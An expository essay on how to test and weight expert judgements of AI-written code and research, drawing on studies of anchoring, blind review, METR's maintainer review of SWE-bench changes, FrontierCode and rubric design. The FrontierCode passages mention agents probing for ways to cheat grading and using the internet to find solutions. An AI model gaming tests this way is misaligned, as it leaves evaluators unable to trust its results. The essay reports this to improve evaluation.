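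A manager's guess can mislead estimators, as a random number can. Aranda and Easterbrook (2005), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, gave people the same description of a software project, but added a guess from a manager who admitted to having no experience of estimating. When the guess was 20 months, the average estimate was more than twice as long as when it was 2 months. The accounting firm should therefore not reveal how many hours it hopes the second currency will take.

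Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers anchor on their own first scores. They asked 108 researchers to review a fake computer science paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. Some reviewers saw the full animation, in which the proposed method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw only a frozen frame, in which the rating reached 2.23. After scoring the paper, this second group learned that a technical fault had frozen the graph, watched the full version and could then revise their scores.

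The frozen graph did lower the first scores. A randomly chosen reviewer who had seen the full graph had a 64% chance of scoring the paper's evaluation higher than a randomly chosen reviewer who had seen the frozen one, counting ties as half. For the overall score, the chance was 59%. After the reviewers who had seen the frozen graph revised their scores, these figures fell to 49% and 50%, so no difference remained.

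This is encouraging for Delphi, which also asks experts to revise their own first answers. But with about 54 people in each group, the percentages are uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, so the trial could have missed a partial effect. This is especially true of the overall score, where the frozen graph had initially made a difference of only nine points. The correction was also unusually clear, and the reviewers had no reason to defend a score that rested on a technical fault. An engineer who has argued that version B is badly designed may find it harder to back down.

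The trial also did not test the effect of seeing someone else's estimate. In the Cybench workshop, Murray and colleagues gave every expert the forecasters' baseline of 25% before asking for estimates. They needed a baseline to measure how much a language model would help the criminals, but seeing it may also have kept the experts' estimates for weaker models close to 25%. Averaging could not remove any such influence, because every expert saw the same number. A future panel could ask experts for their own baselines first, or give different experts different baselines to measure the effect on their estimates.

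### Showing experts an AI judge's score

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) tested whether experts correct a bad score less often when they think it came from an AI. In the preregistered experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were right. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was right, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too generous. Each teacher was randomly told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then gave their own score.

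| Suggested score | Average distance from the fair score, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The suggested score was three points off, and about half or more of that error remained, even though the teachers could work out the fair score from the list. It's unclear how much of this came from anchoring, because no group marked the exercise without a suggested score. Some teachers may also have given credit for effort.

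When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it had the AI label. Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. They found no significant difference for generous scores, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect of the same size.

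The paper's explanation is less convincing than its result. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it competent, but the teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both the harsh and the generous cases. The researchers measured these opinions after the teachers had chosen their scores, and they describe this evidence as suggestive. The effect seemed stronger among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, though some of those comparisons are uncertain. A firm shouldn't assume that engineers who use AI every day will be better at catching its mistakes.

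The safest course is to get each engineer's score and reasons before showing them anyone else's, including an AI judge's. Suppose an AI judge is as accurate as one engineer, each with an error variance of 100, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with theirs. If all six engineers move halfway towards its score, the error variance of their average rises from 42 to 50. If the firm instead keeps their original scores and counts the AI as a seventh judge, the variance falls to 40. A much more accurate AI judge would be worth following, but the firm would need evidence of its accuracy first.

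The firm can still show the engineers the AI's comments afterwards. If the AI reports that version B confuses two payments of $500, they can check whether it does. To see whether the engineers are checking, the firm could plant a few false comments or wrong scores, count how many they correct, and then tell them about the test.

### Biases that the whole panel may share

Private scoring won't correct a bias that all the engineers already have. If all six distrust AI-written code, they will mark it down even without discussing it. Goulas and colleagues studied a label on the score, and a label on the work could have the opposite effect. An engineer might defer to an AI judge but still be prejudiced against an AI programmer.

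The usual remedy is to hide who made the work. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of research papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors who judged the reviews blind preferred the AI ones in the large majority of cases. The editors might have chosen differently if they had known which were which. To measure that effect, an organiser could show the same review to two groups, telling one that an AI wrote it and the other that a human did.

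Hiding the source doesn't always work, because judges may recognise an AI's style. Organisers can check for this by asking the judges at the end to guess who made each piece. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the work wasn't anonymous. The same check works for code, where comments and naming habits can reveal the author.

Blind judges can still prefer work because it is long or well presented. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) added useless text to reviews from a machine-learning conference, and researchers rated the padded versions higher than the originals. This is a particular problem for judging AI work because language models can easily produce long, fluent text. King and Worthington's AI reviews may well have contained better advice, but a preference for them would be more convincing if the reviews being compared were similar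 in length.

A length limit is the simplest remedy, though it can force a good writer to leave out something important. Another is to measure the effect of length and subtract it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the firm can add a term for the difference in length:

log odds that A beats B = log(π_A / π_B) + β × (length of A − length of B)

If β is positive, judges favour longer work even when the estimated strengths are equal. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) adjusted for length and formatting in this way on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of AI answers, and some models moved several places in the ranking. But a longer answer may be better because it covers more, and the adjustment would then remove some of the quality that the firm wants to measure. The firm could instead ask an expert to list the separate points in a report or review and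 check how many are correct and useful.

Polish is harder to remove. An organiser can put all the documents in the same typeface and run all the code through the same formatting tool, but fluent writing will still make a weak argument sound better. Asking for specific tests helps. An engineer who has to enter two invoices for the same amount will find the fault in version B, however tidy the code looks.

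The order in which experts see the work can also affect their judgments. The Queen Elisabeth piano competition draws lots for the playing order, so it should be unrelated to talent. But Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, found that the expert jury tended to rank pianists lower if they played early. The judges may have been holding back high marks in case someone better came along.

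Varying the order of the four versions helps, but six engineers can't balance it perfectly, because each version would need to come first one and a half times. Eight engineers could, with two starting on each version. Pairwise comparisons are easier to balance, since three of the six engineers can see A before B and the other three B before A. Order can still affect individual choices, but it won't consistently help one version. The firm can also check whether the version that comes first wins more than half the time.

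Finally, one good feature can raise an expert's opinion of the rest. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed students one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version also gave higher ratings to his appearance, mannerisms and accent. They mostly denied that liking him had affected these ratings. An engineer who enjoys using version A's invoice form may be too generous about its database code, and asking the engineer to be objective probably won't help much.

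This makes it harder to interpret work that wins on every criterion. King and Worthington found the AI reviews better "by every measure we could construct". The reviews may have been better in every way, but when the same person rates several qualities, the ratings may partly repeat one general impression. King and Worthington also cite a smaller study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know the source of the reviews rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. This mixed result suggests the editors distinguished between at least some of the criteria.

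To reduce the halo effect, the firm can have different engineers judge different qualities, so that whoever scores the database code never sees the invoice form. With only six engineers, this leaves few opinions on each quality. An easier option is to have everyone score the error handling of all four versions before moving on to the next quality. The firm could also test for the effect by giving three engineers version A with its normal interface and three the same code with an ugly interface. If the ugly interface lowers the scores for the database code, the engineers aren't judging the code on its own. With three engineers in each group, though, the test would detect only a large difference.

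## Whether expert judgements of AI-written software and research can be tested

The accounting firm can hide which AI system wrote each version and vary the reading order, but it won't know which of its six engineers judge code well. Under the classical model, the firm would test them on seed questions, which have known answers. But nobody recorded how well built past programs were, only how many hours of work they took. Unless the firm finds another source of known answers, it has to weight the engineers' opinions equally, even if some of them judge badly.

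Expert judgements can be tested against the consensus of other experts only if there is one, and there may not be. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,000 expert scores for some 300 product ideas written by AI. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was often close to 0 and sometimes negative. The experts often agreed more on which ideas were above average, so a panel might use their rough sorting but not their exact scores. Even then, the test would miss any blind spot that all the experts share, like the one the engineers had with version C.

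Organisers can test the engineers' judgements against evidence other than current opinion. They might show the engineers old work whose outcome the organisers already know, such as a code change that a project accepted years ago. They might collect verdicts now and compare them with a later outcome, such as how long the next developer takes to extend the program. Or they might plant a fault in working code and see which engineers find it.

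All of these tests replace the question of quality with a narrower question of fact. A past decision to accept a piece of work records what a few people thought at the time, and they may have been wrong. A later outcome is closer to what the firm cares about, but it also depends on luck and on who does the later work. The answer is certain when a fault has been planted, but an engineer who is good at finding bugs may be poor at judging design.

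### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study that used old work in this way. Its researchers (Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, according to The Decoder) wanted to know whether AI-written code that passes automatic tests is good enough for a real project. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. An AI agent's solution counts as correct on this benchmark if it passes a set of tests.

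Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes, which covered 95 of the benchmark's problems. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests.

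The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so it told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI agents' work more likely to be accepted.

METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged into their programs. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones, or that those had already been merged. They may have guessed because, as METR points out, a maintainer could recognise an old change, and AI-written code often has a recognisable style.

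The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore reports acceptance rates as a share of that figure, so a model whose changes they accept 34% of the time gets 50%. All the human changes passed the tests, so the models' test results need no such adjustment. The averages for the five models are:

| | Share passing the tests | Share maintainers accept | Gap in points | Standard error |
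|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 | 2.2 |
| Relative to human changes | 58% | 33% | 24.2 | 2.7 |

The percentages are calculated from the gaps METR published, on the assumption that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. After the adjustment, about four in ten of the changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge, which METR describes as roughly half.

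The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the gap may differ between projects partly because the reviewers differed.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the change passed the tests but broke something else or didn't properly fix the problem. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more changes from 3.7 that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Anyone can check a maintainer's claim that code doesn't work by running it, but a complaint about style is much harder to check.

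The models also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference could be chance. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the models seemed to improve faster by the maintainers' standard. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

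The agents had one attempt at each problem and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas people usually revise their changes after feedback, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The acceptance rates are also out of date, because the newest models in the study date from late 2025. However, Hong more recently graded newer models on Epoch AI's own work and found none that met the standard for an employee. METR's way of checking its reviewers is still useful.

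### The 68% as a test of the judges

The maintainers turned down 15 of the 47 human changes. If all 47 were good enough, that would be a poor result for experts judging their own projects. Some of the refusals may have been right, though, because a project's standards can change and the original reviewers may have let weak code through. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes about 90% of the way to acceptance, and they rated around 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the last few improvements, and a yes-or-no decision makes it look larger than it was.

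METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to accept a good AI-written change as a good human one, and that they never accept a bad one. To see why the second assumption matters, let q be the share of test-passing AI changes that are good enough, h the chance that a maintainer accepts a good change, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The share that maintainers accept is then:

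a = q × h + (1 − q) × f

Solving for q gives:

q = (a − f) / (h − f)

The averages above imply that a is about 39% and h is 68%. If maintainers accept no bad changes (f = 0), q is 58%, which is consistent with METR's adjusted figures. If they accept one bad change in ten, q falls to 51%, and if they accept one in five, to 40%.

We can't estimate f from the 47 merged changes, because all of them had been good enough for the project. A maintainer who accepted everything would get a perfect score on them. The 31 AI-written changes that failed the tests provide a partial check. METR used them to look for good code that the tests had wrongly failed, and found it for only one of 27 problems, so the maintainers hardly ever accepted code that failed the tests. But METR didn't pick these changes at random, and reviewers may be much more likely to accept code that works but is badly designed than code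 that fails the tests.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 changes. Its 95% range runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error leaves this uncertainty out, so the size of the gap is less certain than reported, though the maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests.

There is far too little evidence to weight the four maintainers individually. If they shared the human changes equally, each reviewed about twelve, so each maintainer's acceptance rate would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. No two maintainers reviewed the same change, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed. METR asked them to rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10. With many more changes whose outcomes are known, it could do a simple test of calibration by checking whether they were right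 more often when they felt sure.

Without human changes for comparison, a rejection is even harder to interpret. In an earlier, smaller study, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's changes passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's own researchers reviewed 15 of the changes, four of which had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. All 15 had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as poor documentation or too few tests. The reviewers were not maintainers, and they did not review anonymous human changes alongside the model's, so nobody knows how many human changes they would have rejected. The tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

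The 2025 comparison included one testable judgement. The reviewers estimated that the four changes that passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of work before a project could merge them. METR calls these estimates very rough, but a developer could check them by doing the work and timing it. Asking how much work remains is also more informative than asking whether a change is acceptable, since a missing comment and a broken design can both lead to a "no".

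### Planted faults and FrontierCode

Planting faults is the most direct way to find out how often an expert accepts bad work. The firm could take sound code, break one thing in some copies, and ask the engineers which copies they would accept. For example, it could remove the check that stops the program from counting a payment twice.

Suppose two engineers each review ten changes with a planted fault and ten without:

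| | Faulty changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | Chance of a fault after a rejection | Chance of a fault after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 64% | 17% |
| Engineer 2 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 86% | 31% |

The last two columns assume that half of all new changes are faulty. Engineer 1 rejects 90% of faulty changes and 50% of sound ones, so the chance that a rejected change is faulty is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. The firm should trust Engineer 2 more after a rejection and Engineer 1 more after an acceptance. A single weight for each engineer would hide this difference. The numbers are rough, since one more false alarm would lower Engineer 2's 86% to 75%.

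Some apparent false alarms may be real faults that the organisers missed. The firm should therefore check every complaint about a supposedly sound change before counting it against the engineer. Engineers who know they are taking a test may search harder than usual, so mixing the planted faults into ordinary work helps.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used deliberately wrong code to test a grading procedure rather than people. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It is meant to measure whether maintainers would merge an AI agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

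These maintainers write down their criteria in advance instead of reviewing the agents' work themselves. Automatic tests and an AI judge then apply the criteria. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, while other criteria, such as readable code, only affect the size of the score. If an agent writes a test for a bug it has fixed, FrontierCode runs that test on the original code. The test should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code can't have detected the bug.

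In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the other lines straight to the error output. Both routes currently lead to the same place, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the message will be split between two places. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to reject the change, even though the program behaves correctly. The firm could plant design flaws like this as well as ordinary bugs, and see which engineers object.

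To test the criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author also writes a correct but unusual solution to check that it passes, and four solutions that should get different scores. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. These solutions would also work well for testing people, because the unusual ones would expose reviewers who reject anything unfamiliar. The main weakness is that the same person writes the criteria and most of the faults, so any problem that person never thought of will be missing from both. The firm could avoid this by asking someone outside the panel, such as an accountant, to plant some of the faults.

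Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. They describe this in one place as a lower rate of accepting wrong solutions, and in another as fewer grading errors of every kind. The best test of whether the criteria capture what maintainers want would be to have maintainers judge the same changes in a blind review, but they report no such review.

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the first revision gives a run zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, for instance by consulting a source that contains the solution. Organisers who test reviewers on old open-source work have the same problem, because the reviewers can often look up what happened to it.

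### Having someone else extend the code

The firm mainly cares how each version will hold up when somebody has to change it, so the most relevant test is to have somebody change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (*Echoes of AI*, 2025) ran such an experiment in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

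Developers who extended the AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who extended code written without AI. The difference is uncertain, with a 95% range from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code. The AI assistants of the time mostly helped people write code, so the results may not apply to agents that write whole programs.

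The range is so wide partly because completion times varied a lot. One developer spent 13 hours on the task, and Borg and his co-authors estimate that people who took breaks needed nearly three times as long as those who didn't. Many developers also estimated their own times because they hadn't finished in one sitting.

This variation makes it hard to test an expert with a single completion time. Suppose version A takes 20% less time to extend than version B, but developers' times typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.8. If one developer extends each version, the one working on A will finish sooner only about 60% of the time. An engineer who correctly preferred A would look wrong in the other 40% of cases. With ten developers on each version, the average times would be in the right order about 80% of the time, but the firm would have to pay for the same work twenty times.

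AI agents make this kind of repetition much cheaper. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four agents and found that they solved fewer tasks, by up to 13.1%, when they built on agent-written code than on human code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Zhang, 2026) gave agents the same task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on average when they started from their own changes, and it was lower for all ten combinations of agent and underlying model.

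The two papers explain the loss somewhat differently. Zhang attributes it mainly to earlier tests that the agent's code already failed, rather than to code that was harder to work with. The other paper found the clearest signs in how the code checked its input and handled errors, while many standard measures of maintainability did not explain the difference.

An engineer could be right that a program is untidy but wrong about whether this will make the next change fail. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had 15 agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Redundant code increased in about three-quarters of the runs, and complexity became more concentrated in a similar share. Most engineers would probably mark such code down. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports "a small piece of evidence" that principles of maintainable code still matter when agents do the work. It is still unclear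 which kinds of untidiness do the most harm, so it would be useful to know which engineers can predict the harm.

The firm could test its engineers' judgements by asking each of them to predict how often an AI agent will succeed in adding a second currency to each version of the program. It would then run the agent 20 times on each version and check the results with new tests. If these tests are weak, the firm will again have several programs that pass everything but differ in quality. The results would show only how easily that agent can change the code. If people are going to maintain the program, the firm also needs a few of them to try adding the currency.

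### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Testing someone's judgement of a research idea takes longer, because somebody has to carry out the idea first. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, began by collecting only judgements. They asked 49 language technology researchers to write one idea each about better ways to prompt language models, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them blind. In a small check, experts could tell the AI ideas from the human ones no better than chance.

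The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored higher whether the analysis averaged over reviews, ideas or reviewers. But the reviewers agreed very little about individual ideas. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66% of the time at one machine-learning conference and 71.9% at another.

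The reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility. The reviewers may have been rating how good an idea would be if it worked.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The organisers assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from:

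| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores, but with so few ideas the differences could be due to chance. Careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the larger drop, because reviewers judged that both groups of papers followed the original ideas about equally closely and had code of similar quality.

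Part of the fall may be due to luck in which ideas the researchers carried out. In the first study, the human ideas averaged 5.1 for expected effectiveness and the AI ideas about 5.5. The ideas in the follow-up had started at 4.8 and 6.0, a gap about 0.8 points wider. If a few unusually harsh or generous reviews caused that extra gap, it would have disappeared in any second round of reviewing. This could explain up to 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the falls in effectiveness for human and AI ideas, leaving at least 1 point unexplained.

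Reviewers at the two stages were also answering somewhat different questions. At the first stage, some explicitly assumed the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether they had, and noticed problems such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers had replaced a planned study with human raters by automatic scoring, which is cheaper and less convincing, but leaving out those six did not change the main result.

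For anyone choosing between ideas, the correlation between the two sets of scores matters more than the averages. If the first reviewers could recognise promising ideas, the ideas they scored highly should also have scored higher after somebody tried them. But the correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers first found more exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the others once tried.

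These correlations are weak evidence that experts can't predict which ideas will work. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Unreliable reviews also hide real relationships. If the two sets of scores have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation that researchers measure will on average be:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

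With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, for example, even a perfect relationship would show up as a correlation of only 0.39. More reviewers per idea would raise the reliabilities, and more ideas would narrow the range, but carrying out ideas is expensive. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,600 per idea before computing costs. At that rate, ten seed questions would cost $26,000.

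The second set of scores was also opinion. For a better seed question, experts would estimate something about the result, such as the probability that the proposed method will beat the best existing one on a particular dataset. The experiment would then show whether it did, though a method can beat the best existing one without teaching anyone anything interesting.

### Building a set of seed questions

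The accounting firm could put together a test for its engineers from questions like these:

- How likely is it that the maintainers merged this change?
- How likely is it that this change will cause the program to lose or misplace a payment?
- How many hours will a new engineer need to add a second currency?

The classical model can score the question about hours directly. For the others, the firm can collect all the cases where an engineer gave a probability of about 80% and check whether the answer was "yes" in about 80% of them. This requires many more questions, because with 20 such cases, even a perfectly calibrated engineer's result would vary by about nine percentage points either way by chance.

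The test needs bad work as well as good, or the firm will repeat the problem with METR's 47 changes. Rejected proposals from the same projects are an obvious source, but projects also reject good code because nobody needs the feature. Changes that a project merged and later had to undo because of a fault are better examples. The firm should avoid any examples the engineers may remember or can look up.

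Testing engineers on 20 good and 20 bad changes would probably reveal any who accept nearly everything or reject most good work, but the results could not justify giving one competent engineer 31% of the weight and another 24%. The firm would do better to leave out the engineers who clearly fail and weight the rest equally.

None of these studies checked whether people who are good at finding planted faults are also good at predicting how hard a program will be to extend, or whether either skill makes someone a better judge of overall quality. The firm could test this by giving its engineers several kinds of question. If the same people did well on all of them, the firm would have some reason to trust their opinions on questions it can't check. Otherwise, it should ask each engineer only about what they have shown they can judge.

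The firm can also create seed questions for the next panel by recording the engineers' forecasts and what happens afterwards. But if it uses only version A, it won't learn whether version D would have been easier to maintain. Paying for one small extension to each of the other three versions would give it something to compare A with, although results from a single attempt at each would be noisy.

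## Whether comparing works better than scoring against written criteria

Once the firm knows which engineers it can trust, it still has to choose what to ask them. When they compared the four versions in pairs, they put A first, but a ranking doesn't tell anyone what to repair. The firm could write a rubric instead. Suppose it lists ten criteria, three of which an accountant calls essential: every payment must reach the right invoice, a correction must keep the original figure, and the tax report must agree with the ledger. The other seven cover things like readable code and clear error messages. The table sets the results beside those of the earlier comparisons, including the ones with R, the old program that only just met the firm's standard:

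| Version | Criteria met, of 10 | Essential fault | Wins against the other versions, of 18 | Engineers who preferred it to R, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Loses a payment | 14 | 2 |
| B | 7 | Matches payments by amount alone | 11 | 1 |
| C | 9 | Erases the old figure in a correction | 7 | 1 |
| D | 6 | None | 4 | 0 |

C meets the most criteria, A wins the most comparisons, and D is the only version without an essential fault. None of the versions is as good as R.

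### What written criteria add

A rubric shows what is wrong, so the firm can send B's fault straight to whoever will fix it. Engineers who compare versions can give reasons too, but each will mention whatever stood out. If nobody mentions payments, the firm won't know whether payments work or nobody tried them.

Criteria also let one expert's knowledge guide the whole panel. The engineers liked C's short code for corrections because they didn't know that accountants keep the original figure. The six engineers could outvote an accountant who joined as a seventh judge in every comparison, but if the accountant writes one line of the rubric instead, all six can find the fault without knowing any bookkeeping.

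Judges who compare freely may also give the same features different weights. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* (van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2022) introduces a study in which judges of argumentative texts considered much the same features but disagreed about how much some of them mattered. In another study, handwriting and missing answers influenced the comparisons. A rubric can fix the weights and leave handwriting out, although untidy writing may still lead a judge to give lower scores on the other criteria.

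Scores against written criteria also stay the same when the competition improves, unlike the firm's Bradley–Terry ratings. If a fifth version joined the study and rated 400 points above A, keeping the average at 1500 would lower A's rating from 1675 to 1560, even though A's code had not changed. A would still meet eight of the ten criteria. Fixing R's rating would also keep the scale from shifting, provided R is a sound standard.

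Vague criteria bring back the problem of harsh and lenient judges, since two engineers can disagree about whether an error message is clear. Rubrics work best when each item is a fact, such as a company's valuation, which can be right or wrong in a way that a logo can't. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. About 90% of the tasks ask for a text response, and an AI model checks the output against a list of separate facts. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable because the items are fairly objective.

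### Missing criteria and misleading totals

Critics usually complain that rubrics leave out important aspects of quality. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, from architecture to audio production. In preliminary evaluations, they tried a detailed rubric for each project but found that work could satisfy the items and still fail professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to an overall judgement. Their experience is useful because they tried both methods on AI work, but they did not run a controlled test of which method judges better.

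The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that asks for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model with no textures. This would have met the criterion "includes a photorealistic render." Now that this failure is known, a rubric can require the picture to match the model, but whoever writes it has to keep anticipating new kinds of failure. Comparing submissions can miss the problem too, because a judge who never opens the 3D model will also prefer the attractive picture.

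Adding up the criteria can also hide a serious failure. C meets nine out of ten, but failing the tenth would get the firm into trouble with an auditor.

Epoch AI's test of its own work shows how misleading a total can be. Six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

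The best models averaged 65%, well short of the 100% Epoch needed before it could hand over a task. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may have earned their points on the easier items. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

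Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the result. Suppose a task has ten necessary criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

Real faults tend to occur together, so these figures are rough. But they show how a model can improve a great deal on the rubric while finishing hardly any tasks, then start finishing many quite suddenly.

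The choice of tasks also made it more likely that the models would fail all of them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If they had kept the task, the models would have succeeded at least once.

No model met the employee standard in Hong's November 2026 test either, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so whether their work passed depended on whom Epoch would otherwise have hired. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so hand grading revealed a difference that the benchmarks did not show. The grading also showed what to improve on research tasks, where the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled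 to pick out the key findings.

A rubric can avoid misleading totals by making some criteria compulsory, as FrontierCode does. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a study by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, that used 322 jobs people had already completed. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall. An AI agent was counted as completing a job only if it met every critical and important criterion.

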